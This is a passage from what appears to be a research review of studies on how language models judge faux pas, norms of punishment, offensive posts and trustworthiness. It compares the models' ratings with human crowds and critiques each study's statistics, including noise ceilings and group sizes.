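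*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models up to GPT-5.1 on 46 kinds of task. Its 127 faux pas questions are grouped with questions on sarcasm, lies and jokes, and most scores in this group were between 80% and 95%. Two people independently answered each faux pas question and agreed 93% of the time, so the better models have little room left to improve. People checked the questions and proposed answers, but GPT-5.1 wrote most of them, which may have made the questions easier for GPT-5.1 and similar models. The questions also offer four options to choose from, which is easier than explaining unaided what went wrong.

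None of these later studies gave the newest models the original stories with the original all-or-nothing scoring, which would be a stricter test. Such scoring still makes a large difference on a related task, keeping track of who believes what. A model that loses track of what the speaker believes will sometimes mistake a faux pas for an insult. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a rerun of a 2023 test of belief tracking, in which a scenario counts only if the model answers every version of the question correctly. GPT-4 had scored 12.3 out of 100. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60, compared with 87.5 for people.

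### How others will react

Suppose the two onlookers in the corridor think Tom has insulted Mara. They might confront him, gossip about him later or do nothing. Metanorms are the shared expectations about how to respond when someone breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tests models' knowledge of them.

The study used 450 short descriptions of bad behaviour from a collection based largely on Reddit posts, such as someone wearing his friend's and brother's underwear, with a male and a female version of each. Between them, 871 Americans judged what the offender in each scenario would feel and how three kinds of observer would react: family and close friends, more distant contacts such as coworkers, and strangers. Participants chose from eight emotions and eight responses, and gave separate answers for what observers would do and what they should do. Six models,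 including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions and were not told to imitate anyone.

People expected observers who were closer to the offender to be more likely to confront them. The share of direct confrontations, verbal or physical, fell from 35% for family and close friends to 12.5% for distant contacts and 8% for strangers. The share of "do nothing" rose across the same groups, from 22% to 38% to 60%. People also thought that observers would gossip but shouldn't.

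GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the behaviour about as wrong as people did, while Claude Opus 4.5 rated it as less wrong. All three came fairly close on how often offenders would feel shame or guilt, but were less accurate about how observers would react. They and the three smaller open models predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation, although the first three and one of the open models did shift towards "do nothing" for strangers. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models shifted from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

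A tendency to pick the majority answer does not explain this. For strangers, that answer was "do nothing", so a model that picked it would have predicted too little punishment.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also misjudged observers' emotions. They overestimated the contempt that distant contacts and strangers would feel, by up to 18%. People expected some observers to feel shame or guilt themselves, such as a sister who is mortified by what her brother has done and apologises for him. They expected this most often of the offender's family and close friends (19%). The models put it at between 4% and 11% for close observers and at almost zero for the rest.

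The models differed in the errors they made. When judging how strangers would feel, Claude Opus 4.5 had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73, so it missed some reactions that people expected. Llama 4 Scout had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.96, so it caught nearly all of those reactions but added many that people did not expect. Their F1 scores were 0.76 and 0.80, too close to show this difference. GPT-5.2's pattern was closer to Llama's.

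Rai and colleagues also conclude that models get worse at predicting punishment as the observer becomes more distant. They report average F1 scores for predicting what observers would do: 0.8 for close ties, 0.7 for distant contacts and 0.48 for strangers. Elsewhere they give 0.69 for close ties and 0.56 for distant contacts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some of the drop would occur without any loss of skill, because F1 tends to fall as the predicted outcome becomes rarer. A program that always predicted punishment would score 0.88 if 78% of cases led to punishment, but only 0.57 if 40% did.

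Each scenario also had few ratings. Each person rated three scenarios, which gives about six ratings per scenario, or three for each version. The human baseline comes from a leave-one-out comparison, so each person may have been compared with only two others. This affects the scores on individual scenarios more than the overall percentages, which combine thousands of answers.

The researchers suggest that the models' punitive bias could come from training text that contains more outrage than everyday restraint, or from later training that rewards decisive answers and open condemnation. They tested neither idea and used only one wording of the prompt. They also did not observe what people actually do when someone misbehaves. They note that people tend to overestimate how readily others punish. If the crowd did so here, real onlookers would be even more likely to let Tom's remark pass than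 the crowd predicted, and the models would be less accurate than the comparison suggests.

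## Judging whether a message is offensive

Online platforms increasingly use language models to decide which messages to remove. Much of the research on offence therefore uses datasets of real posts, although these usually lack the context that a scenario provides.

To build a dataset of offensiveness ratings, researchers often select posts that are likely to offend, because most posts are harmless. For instance, they search for slurs or pick posts that an automatic toxicity detector scores highly. Several annotators then rate each post, and the researchers combine the ratings into a consensus. Alipour and colleagues merged five such datasets, with 219,359 ratings in total.

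| Dataset | Posts | Annotators | Ratings per post | What annotators judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 626 | 177 | 5.3 | How toxic, hateful, disrespectful or offensive a post is (1 to 5) |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,263 | 7,725 | 2.3 | Whether a comment is hate speech (yes, no, unclear) |
| NLPositionality | 299 | 412 | 14.8 | Whether a post is hate speech (three-point scale) |
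| POPQUORN | 1,500 | 243 | 8.1 | How offensive a comment is (1 to 5) |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 44,232 | 280 | 2.5 | Whether a post could offend anyone (yes, maybe, no) |

Annotators for different datasets answered different questions. Hate speech attacks people as members of a group, such as women or Muslims, so an insult to one person can be offensive without being hate speech. It is also easier to agree that a post could offend someone than to say that it is offensive. The datasets also differ in who annotated them. POPQUORN's annotators match the American adult population on age, gender and ethnicity, whereas more than 80% of those for the Social Bias Inference Corpus are White.

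### Two models against five crowds

Alipour and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two models from 2024, the same questions as the annotators and had them briefly justify each rating. Correlations between the models' ratings and the consensus ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. In a leave-one-out comparison, the models did better than individual annotators on Annotators with Attitudes, NLPositionality and POPQUORN, and about as well on the other two datasets.

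The other two datasets have the fewest ratings per post, so their noise ceilings are low. The correlation of 0.47 on Measuring Hate Speech therefore doesn't show that models are bad at recognising hate speech. The small crowds also put people at a disadvantage, yet the models only matched the typical annotator.

Averages can hide ratings that no person would give. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) counted how often four small open models chose a label that none of a post's annotators had chosen. The models were appropriately less certain about posts that divided people, but the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones in labels that no annotator had chosen. Such a label is not always a mistake, because five or six annotators may not choose every reasonable answer.

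### Whose judgements the models match

Alipour and colleagues then calculated a separate consensus for each gender and ethnic group. The table shows how closely the models' ratings correlated with those of Black and White annotators.

| Dataset | GPT-4o mini: Black | GPT-4o mini: White | Gemini 1.5 Flash: Black | Gemini 1.5 Flash: White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
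| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| POPQUORN | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Both models agreed less with Black than with White annotators in every dataset. No other group difference was consistent. For instance, the models agreed more with women than with men in four datasets, but more with men in the fifth. The gap between Black and White annotators was less consistent when the researchers used majority votes instead of averages. On Annotators with Attitudes, Gemini's correlation with the majority vote was 0.85 for Black annotators and 0.84 for White annotators.

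Some of the gap probably comes from the size of the groups. About 13% of POPQUORN's annotators are Black and 79% are White, so a post with eight ratings typically has six from White annotators and at most one or two from Black annotators. An average of one or two ratings is much noisier than an average of six. Suppose a single rater's reliability is 0.36 in both groups, as in the earlier example, and a model captures both groups' views equally well. If the model correlates at 0.67 with the average of six White annotators, it will correlate at only about 0.46 with one Black annotator and 0.55 with the average of two. GPT-4o mini's figure was 0.42, so there may still be a real difference between the groups, but it would be much smaller than the gap in the table.

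### Difficult posts and sensitive annotators

A second analysis by Alipour and colleagues avoids this problem by using individual ratings. Their regression predicts whether a model gives exactly the same rating as a particular annotator, which happens about 60% of the time. With only gender, ethnicity and the dataset as predictors, its pseudo-R² was 0.015. (Pseudo-R² measures how much better a regression predicts than a constant guess, with 0 meaning no better.) The researchers then added three confounders, which are factors that can make two groups look different for reasons other than group membership.

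The first is the difficulty of the post, which they measured by how widely its ratings spread. If pₖ is the share of annotators who chose option k out of K options, then

difficulty = −Σ pₖ log(K × pₖ)

The measure of disagreement is zero when the ratings are spread evenly over all the options, and lowest when everyone agrees. Models matched annotators less often on difficult posts.

Another confounder is the annotator's sensitivity, meaning how high her rating ranks among all ratings of the same post. Models matched sensitive annotators more often. The last confounder is group agreement, meaning how close an annotator's rating is to the average for her gender or ethnic group. Models more often matched annotators whose ratings were close to this average.

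With these confounders and a control for how offensive the rating was, pseudo-R² rose to 0.213. Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because if five annotators give a post five different ratings, a model can match only one of them, however capable it is. The difference between Black and White annotators grew slightly when the regression included the confounders, so they do not explain it. The difference is small, though. A model with a 60% chance of matching a White annotator has about a 57% chance of matching a comparable Black annotator.

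The confounders help explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. Huaman Sun and colleagues found that models were closest to White people and women on POPQUORN, but Schäfer and colleagues found no such advantage for women in the same dataset. On NLPositionality, Santy and colleagues found that GPT-4 was closest to Asian Americans. Models tend to call posts offensive, so they will seem closer to any group that happened to get more clearly offensive posts or to include more sensitive annotators. The results also depend on the measure used. In the merged data, correlations were higher for women in most datasets, but exact matches were slightly more common for men.

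### Asking for a group's view

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared the judgements of 23 open models with those of different annotator groups on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. When the models were not told whose view to take, their judgements were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, and equally close to those of men and women. The researchers also checked their group comparisons after adjusting for differences in the number of ratings, so group size is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

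When Occhipinti and colleagues told models whose view to take by giving them a demographic profile, the models' judgements moved closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness. Profiles can also exaggerate differences between groups. Four men and four women rated a sweary comment about laws restricting what women can do with their bodies, and the two groups had the same average rating. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84% when told to answer as a woman and 12% when told to answer as a man.

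Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, prompted five small open models with every combination of age, gender, race, education and occupation. On POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, three of the models did best with no demographic information. Race was the only attribute that sometimes helped the other two.

Models do better when they predict a percentage for a broad group. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 women, 50 men and 50 non-binary people. They asked models and other people what percentage of each group would find each comment toxic. Several GPT models had smaller errors than a typical person, even one who belonged to the group being predicted. For women's judgements, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

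Here people and models both predicted what others think, a comparison missing from the research on everyday norms. The people tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic. However, estimating roughly what most women find toxic is a different task from predicting where two groups will disagree. People were better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. In a second dataset, errors grew as the group became more specific or less common. Models' built-in reasoning modes did not reliably help, and sometimes made the estimates worse because the model applied its own definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say.

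### The same words from a friend or a student

A message can be fine in one relationship and offensive in another. For *Your spouse needs professional help*, Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023) collected 12,236 judgements of whether a message would be appropriate in one of 49 relationships, such as friend to friend, student to teacher, or landlord to tenant. Annotators first decided whether anyone would plausibly say the message in that relationship. If so, they judged whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable.

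Whether a remark is appropriate depends on the relationship between the speaker and the listener. "You're so grown up now!" was appropriate from a grandparent but not from a student to a teacher, and "You need to get out more" was appropriate from a friend or sibling but not from a stranger. Teasing depends especially on closeness, since best friends may hear "you are so dumb" as a joke. Power matters too. A blunt correction that is acceptable from a boss can be inappropriate from an employee.

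The best model, a version of Flan-T5 that the researchers trained on these judgements, had an F1 score of 0.70 for finding inappropriate messages, compared with 0.40 for random guessing. Perspective API, a Google toxicity detector that many platforms have used, scored 0.16 because it found only about 10% of the inappropriate messages. The test was especially hard for Perspective API because it rates the words alone, and the researchers had deliberately looked for messages whose meaning depends on the relationship between sender and recipient.

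The trained models labelled too many messages inappropriate. The best one also had trouble finding the inappropriate messages between friends or siblings, where most things are acceptable and teasing is hard to tell from hurting. To estimate how often relationships matter, the researchers applied this model to 47,801 lines of film dialogue. Of the lines it labelled appropriate in the original relationship, it labelled about 19% inappropriate in another. That figure may be too high, since the model tended to label too many messages inappropriate.

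Knowing the relationship between two people also helps a model detect implicit insults. "Do you need help writing that?" is a normal question from a teacher, but it can sound condescending from a student. Jurgens and colleagues had the model judge each message in every relationship, then used the pattern of answers to detect condescension. This method scored 0.71 on a set with equal numbers of condescending and other comments, compared with 0.65 for a larger version of BERT trained directly on the comments. On a set where condescension was less common, BERT did better (0.68 against 0.62).

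The standard in this study is the judgement of five annotators, all of whom also wrote the study, rather than a crowd's consensus. Usually only one annotator judged each combination of message and relationship. When two of them rated the same messages, their agreement on appropriateness was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.92 after they discussed what the messages meant, so most of their disagreements were about meaning rather than appropriateness.

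### Over-flagging and the word "you"

Recent models still call many more messages offensive than people do. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared models' judgements with crowd ratings of 1.25 million comments on news sites. Of these comments, 7.6% were called toxic by at least half of their raters. Claude Haiku 5.5 called 22% of the comments toxic, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 called 27% of a smaller sample toxic.

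Many of the false alarms come from the word "you" and related words such as "your". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those with none of these words and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

To test whether the word "you" was responsible, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a discussion. Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Replacing "they" with "you" in other harmless comments raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%. All seven models in the study had the same bias. It persisted when the researchers adjusted the models' thresholds to flag only as many comments as the crowd did, so the models being stricter overall does not explain it.

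Some sensitivity to "you" is reasonable, because insulting someone directly is usually worse than insulting a third person. Raters can also be too lenient. None objected to "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child," which most people would find rude. But lenient majorities explain little of the rise in Haiku's false alarms, which was almost as steep among comments that had no votes for toxicity, insults or any other kind of abuse.

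The original raters, who saw each comment without the one it answered, called 7.2% of a set of replies toxic. Other raters, who saw both comments, called only 1.2% of the same replies toxic. Replies deep in a discussion contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels give the false impression that discussions become more toxic as they go on. Showing Haiku the earlier comment increased this distortion instead of correcting it.

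### Missed hostility

Models can also miss hostility that they recognise elsewhere. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four Chinese models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases with fixed answers. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases. They then compared versions of 421 sentence templates that differed only in the group mentioned.

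Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the version about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate this difference.

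False alarms were common when someone quoted abuse to object to it. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 such cases, sometimes while acknowledging that the words were a quotation. In most of the mistakes that all four models shared, they labelled personal abuse such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech, a term HateCheck reserves for attacks on protected groups. Those errors concern the definition of hate speech, and the models were right that the remark is offensive.

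### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with affection or pride. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word and had 21 members of the targeted groups annotate them. Agreement was low even among these annotators, at 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators also gave separate answers for an author inside the group and one outside it. For the n-word and the f-word, Perspective API's scores fitted the answers about outsiders better, which suggests that it in effect treats authors as outsiders.

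In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used the same posts to test eight older models, four of them general models (including GPT-4o) and four built for moderation. Their agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 again means chance agreement. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems beat that, both after the researchers added explanations of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Agreement was highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word.

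Chance and Chang see this as evidence that the systems serve Black users worst. That may be true, but agreement among the annotators follows the same order, and no system could closely match the majority judgement of people who barely agree. The annotators were also told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt only defined the task. Neither point excuses the performance of WildGuard, a moderation system that flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

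Adding explanations improved some systems and made others worse. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved most. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers told it that reclaimed language was allowed. But it also became more lenient towards derogatory posts, so it flagged fewer reclaimed slurs without getting better at telling them from real abuse.

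## Judging whom to trust

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person. It rests on that person's perceived competence, benevolence and integrity, and how much each matters depends on what is at risk. A colleague's skill with spreadsheets doesn't matter when you decide whether to tell them a secret, but a parent choosing a babysitter wants all three qualities.

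These perceptions do not always make a person willing to trust, and a person does not always act on that willingness. Mara may think well of Tom and still not confide in him, because she would lose her job if the secret got out. Studies measure trust at different stages. Some ask what a person is like, some ask how much money to lend her, and some have a model send money in a game, so a result from one kind of study may not hold for the others.

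Judgements of trust are also prone to the halo effect, the tendency to let one good impression of a person raise all other ratings. Raters often lack evidence on the trait that matters, so somebody who finds Tom kind may assume that he is discreet.

Models do worst at judging how competent a text makes someone look and at basing an impression on what a person does rather than who the person is. When they rate someone whose character has been described, or decide how much money to send a stranger, their answers often differ from human answers without being clearly wrong.

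### Managers, borrowers and babysitters

Lerman and Dover tested five models, including GPT-5, on five decisions: how to rate a manager, how much to lend a small business owner, how much to donate to a charity's founder, whether to join a guided trip, and whether to trust a babysitter. The descriptions presented the person as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, and also varied age, religion and gender. The researchers ran 43,200 simulations and recruited about a thousand people through Prolific for comparison.

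Both people and models favoured those who seemed competent, honest and well-meaning. The three traits strongly predicted how much the model trusted the person in most combinations of model and scenario, though only weakly in some.

In the manager scenario, the researchers also asked for ratings of the manager's traits from 1 to 5, to check that the descriptions had the intended effect. The models rated a trait 3.22 to 3.58 points higher, out of a possible 4, when the description was favourable. People's ratings rose by only 1.28 to 1.57 points. These are ratings of character, so they do not show that the models' willingness to trust also changes more than twice as much as people's.

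The other main contrast is in how people and models combine the traits. According to *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026), a summary of the study from the researchers' institution, Hebrew University, people blend the traits into one general impression, while models score them "almost like separate columns in a spreadsheet". Lerman calls people's judgements "messy and holistic" and the models' cleaner. But a person's judgements can be messy just because her answers contain random error. They are holistic if she lets kindness count towards competence, and only that would be a different way of judging.

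### How much of the contrast is noise?

Random error cannot easily explain why people's trait ratings moved less than the models' did. If some participants rate a manager half a point too high and others half a point too low, the average stays the same. Careless answers do shrink the difference between good and bad managers, because someone who never read the description rates both the same. But if everyone else had answered exactly as the models did, 55% to 60% of the participants would have had to be careless to produce the human figures, which is far more than is plausible on Prolific.

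A more likely explanation is that people treat a short description as weak evidence. Most adults have met a manager who was less kind than their reputation suggested. A model that rates the manager near 5 is taking the description as fact, which is reasonable because the manager was invented for the experiment. But people can also reasonably answer 4 if they treat the description as someone's opinion, which could be wrong.

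Noise is no better at explaining the blending of traits. Random errors that are unrelated from one rating to the next weaken correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first rating × reliability of second rating)

If a person's impressions of competence and kindness correlate at 0.8, and each rating has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.4. Noisy ratings therefore probably understate how much people blend the traits together.

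Rating habits are harder to rule out. Some people give everybody high marks, which makes all their ratings rise together even if they have no general impression of the manager. Averaging many people's ratings of the same description would separate the two explanations, because generous and harsh raters cancel out. If there is a halo effect, a manager described as kind but unskilled will still get a higher average competence rating than one described as cold and unskilled.

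Noise clearly affects how well a regression fits. A regression on the three traits predicts each answer from the description, so it can't predict the part of an answer that depends on who gave it. The regression fits the language models' answers better partly because they give nearly the same answer each time, so the better fit doesn't show that people use the traits less.

### Whom would you like to know?

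*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for this kind of noise in a related judgement. Social attraction is how likeable and easy to get along with somebody seems, and how much one would want that person as a friend. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted profiles based on ten characteristics, including warmth, authenticity, entitlement and a tendency to harm others through their relationships, and the researchers revised the drafts. Some profiles were meant to be attractive, others mixed or unattractive.

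In the first experiment, 34 models rated each of 12 student profiles three times on a scale from 1 to 7. Every model's average rating was highest for the attractive group and lowest for the unattractive one. Agreement between repeated ratings by the same model was 0.965, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the models used the scale differently, with overall averages ranging from 3.87 to 5.09.

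For the comparison with people, 198 participants and 14 of the models rated six shorter profiles, two from each group. Differences between the profiles accounted for only 53% to 56% of the variation in individual people's ratings, so even a perfect analysis of the text could explain little more than half of it. Comparing different people is not the same as asking one model three times, but the models also agreed closely with one another about which profiles were more attractive.

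About a hundred people rated each profile in each version, so the averages contained almost no noise, but the models' ratings were still more extreme. In one version, people's average ratings were 5.57 for the attractive group, 4.31 for the mixed group and 2.79 for the unattractive group, while the models' were 6.23, 4.18 and 2.22. The gap between the attractive and unattractive groups was 44% larger for the models. Careless participants would have to make up about 31% of the sample to explain this difference, but only two of the 200 people recruited failed the attention check.

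The exaggeration is therefore real, but it is much smaller than in the manager scenario and smaller than the differences between people. An individual's ratings of the attractive and unattractive groups were typically 0.8 to 1 point from the crowd's average, while the combined models' ratings were about 0.6 points away. The exaggeration mostly doesn't matter for predicting which of two profiles people would prefer, but it does matter when the rating itself is needed, for example to decide whether a profile passes a threshold.

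Mahmud and colleagues report correlations of 0.98 between people's average ratings and the models', but the design makes high correlations easy to achieve. The six profiles form three well-separated pairs, so a rater who put every profile in the right pair but reversed the order within each pair would still have a rank correlation of 0.83. The observed rank correlations were 0.89 and 0.94. Six profiles are too few to show much about whether models can make finer distinctions, and the models differed from people on one of the few that could be tested. They rated Theo, who shows little warmth and is not always available, as less likeable than people did. The researchers did not vary Theo's characteristics separately, so the reason is unclear.

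Being likeable is also not the same as being trustworthy. The models' favourite in the first experiment was Dominic, who holds groups together. In the version of his profile that Mahmud and colleagues print, he also avoids conflict and is slow to admit that something is wrong. He might make an excellent friend, but a colleague who needed early warning of a problem should be wary of relying on him.

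### Age, religion and gender

Lerman and Dover found that models sometimes treated people differently because of demographic details alone. Older people often got better outcomes, though sometimes younger people did. Religion mattered most in decisions about money, and gender mattered for some models in some scenarios. The models also disagreed, and in some cases one rewarded a trait that another penalised.

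Hebrew University quotes Dover as saying that the models' biases can be more systematic and predictable than people's, and sometimes stronger. The claim that they are more systematic and predictable is hard to separate from the difference in sample size. Even if the models' and people's answers varied equally, 43,200 answers would give standard errors less than a sixth as large as 1,000 answers would, so a bias of the same size could be obvious in the models and undetectable in people. The models' answers also vary less, which widens the gap. A fair comparison would use the sizes of the effects, such as how many dollars' difference a borrower's religion makes, rather than the number that are statistically significant.

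Matching people's judgements would not excuse a model here. A lender in the United States who offered less money because of an applicant's religion would be breaking the law, even if the average person would do the same. This is one of the few trust judgements with a clear standard other than the crowd.

Mahmud and colleagues found no significant effect of gender, whether they changed the names and pronouns in their six profiles or only the pronouns of someone called Alex. This is consistent with Lerman and Dover, who found gender effects only in certain models and scenarios. Detailed profiles of someone's character may also leave less room for stereotypes than a loan application does.

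### Recognising trust in a post

In these experiments, the researchers describe a person's character directly. Ordinary text is less direct, so a reader has to infer from a writer's opinions, insults and jokes whether the writer considers somebody trustworthy. SocKET's trustworthiness tasks do not test this inference because they mostly concern unreliable messages.

*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) uses a dataset called W&C-Sent. The name refers to warmth and competence, the two dimensions on which people judge one another, according to an influential theory in social psychology. The paper divides warmth into trust, which covers honesty and good intentions, and sociability, which covers friendliness. Its "trust" therefore combines much of what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence and integrity.

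The dataset has 1,633 pairs, each with a sentence from social media and a target. The targets are Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama, Donald Trump, women, religious people, atheists and climate activists. Annotators on Prolific rated what each sentence conveys about its target on a scale from −3 (for example, high distrust) to +3, with 0 for neutral or no information. Between four and seven people rated each pair on each dimension (trust, sociability and competence), and the researchers averaged their ratings. Mostly different people rated each dimension.

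The same post can get very different scores on different dimensions. A post suggesting that Trump would probably be the American Hitler got −3 for trust, −3 for sociability and +2 for competence.

The table shows the annotators' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the scores of three models. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 received only instructions, while BERTweet, a small model built for tweets, had been trained on part of the dataset.

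| | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among annotators | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Exact rating: GPT-4o | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| Exact rating: GPT-5.2 | 41% | 31% | 28% |
| Exact rating: BERTweet | 35% | 46% | 36% |
| Within one point: GPT-4o | 91% | 92% | 80% |
| Low, neutral or high: GPT-4o | 86% | 80% | 63% |
| Low, neutral or high: GPT-5.2 | 81% | 83% | 49% |
| Low, neutral or high: BERTweet | 79% | 81% | 74% |

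Ayesh and colleagues conclude that models struggle with all three dimensions, noting that none gave the exact rating more than half the time. For trust, this conclusion is too harsh. The average trust ratings of two random halves of the annotators correlated at 0.76, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts into a reliability of 0.86 for the whole group. The published figures imply that the averages have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the chance error in an average is about

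1.9 × √(1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.7 points

An error of that size often moves an average from one whole number to the next. If the errors follow a bell curve, even a perfect predictor would give the exact rating only about half the time and come within one point about 95% of the time. GPT-4o's rates of 43% and 91% are not far below those.

By the same calculation, the limit is about 51% for sociability and 47% for competence. GPT-4o scores noticeably below the limit on sociability and furthest below it on competence, by about 13 points. Low agreement among annotators makes it harder to score well on competence, but it doesn't explain the whole gap.

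GPT-5.2's 49% on competence looks especially poor, since always answering "low" would be right about 47% of the time. The labels may explain part of this result. Neutral is the correct answer for roughly a quarter of the competence items on the seven-point scale, but for only 10% of the dataset when there are three labels. The three-way labels seem to count even a slight leaning as low or high. If so, a model is marked wrong for answering "neutral" when a post barely touches on the target's ability.

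Adding examples to the prompt tended to worsen performance. GPT-4o's accuracy on the three trust labels fell from 86% to 77%. The researchers reviewed cases where examples had particularly hurt GPT-4o and a smaller model, and found many unwarranted neutral answers and a tendency to take sarcasm literally.

### A halo in the writing

Trust and sociability ratings in W&C-Sent correlated at 0.79, and trust and competence at 0.67. This looks like a halo effect. Different people rated each dimension, so the effect must come largely from the posts rather than from individual annotators. People who distrust Clinton, for example, tend to write as though she were also unpleasant and incompetent.

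Correcting for noise with the earlier formula raises the correlations to about 0.94 and 0.85, so trust and sociability are nearly the same thing in these posts. Trust also correlated at 0.72 with how positive or negative a post was overall. A model could therefore score well by detecting whether the writer likes the target, without distinguishing trust from sociability.

About a tenth of the pairs (159) have ratings that point in different directions, as in the post about Trump and Hitler. These pairs would be a much better test of whether a model recognises trust specifically. They also resemble situations where the distinction matters, because the most dangerous people to confide in are often very likeable.

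### Who somebody is and what they do

People judge whether someone can keep a secret by what that person has done with other people's secrets. *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* (Tak, 2025) summarises a study which suggests that language models may give such conduct too little weight. Tak and three other researchers generated nearly 26,000 short events in which one person does something to another, such as a professor praising a student. They compared the language models' impressions with the predictions of affect control theory, a sociological model that calculates an impression from the actor's identity, the behaviour and the recipient.

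In the theory, the behaviour and the recipient strongly affect the impression an actor makes. For example, a doctor who insults a patient makes a worse impression than one who comforts a patient. But according to the abstract of *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, the actor's identity overwhelmingly determined the impression in most of the models, regardless of the behaviour or the recipient.

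The researchers also tested whether alignment training (instruction tuning and training on human preferences) brings models' impressions closer to the theory. They compared several models built on Llama 3 and given different kinds of later training, with GPT-4 as a baseline. The training changed the models' impressions, but not in a consistent direction. Some models became more extreme and others moved further from the theory. Tak reports that these shifts were hard to predict and seldom made a model more sensitive to context.

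The two tasks supply different evidence, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Lerman and Dover's finding that models respond strongly to a person's traits. Lerman and Dover's descriptions present the person as trustworthy or not. In an event such as "the neighbour betrays the widow", the verb is the only evidence of character, and the reader has to infer whether the neighbour is trustworthy. A model may be good at using someone else's judgement of a person but bad at judging a person from their conduct.

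Some of the disagreement could be the theory's error, because the models were compared with a theory's predictions rather than a crowd's ratings of the same events. This applies particularly to the odd combinations that the researchers generated mechanically. The models are also old. Recent models handle much longer and subtler stories, as the tests of faux pas and belief show, and may well give more weight to behaviour. Researchers could settle the matter by giving both people and current models pairs of events that differ only in the verb.

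Models can also form impressions of the people who write to them. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) found that models asked for their impressions of users gave inconsistent answers, which could be strongly skewed towards the positive. The researchers therefore trained probes, small programs that estimate an impression from a model's internal activity. The impressions they recovered predicted the quality of the model's replies and how much it hedged. A model may therefore rate a user favourably when asked, while a different impression influences how it treats them. Most studies of trust rely on stated ratings and would miss this difference.

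### Trust measured in dollars

Economists have people play the trust game instead of asking them how trusting they are. Ann receives $10 and may send any part of it to Ben, a stranger. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and Ben decides how much to give back. If Ann sends $6, Ben gets $18. Ann then finishes with $13 ($4 + $9) if he returns half, or $4 if he returns nothing. The amount Ann sends measures her trust, and the share Ben returns measures his trustworthiness.

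If Ann sends x dollars and Ben returns a share r of the tripled sum, she finishes with

10 − x + 3xr

The sender comes out ahead only if r, the share of the tripled money that the receiver returns, is more than one third. In a meta-analysis of trust games between people, the average share was 0.372, so a sender who trusted a stranger with $6 got back about $6.70 on average, a gain of only about $0.70.

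In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had older models play Ann's part as 53 invented people with different ages, jobs and backgrounds. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average, compared with about $6 for people in an earlier study. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's trust behaviour is closely aligned with people's.

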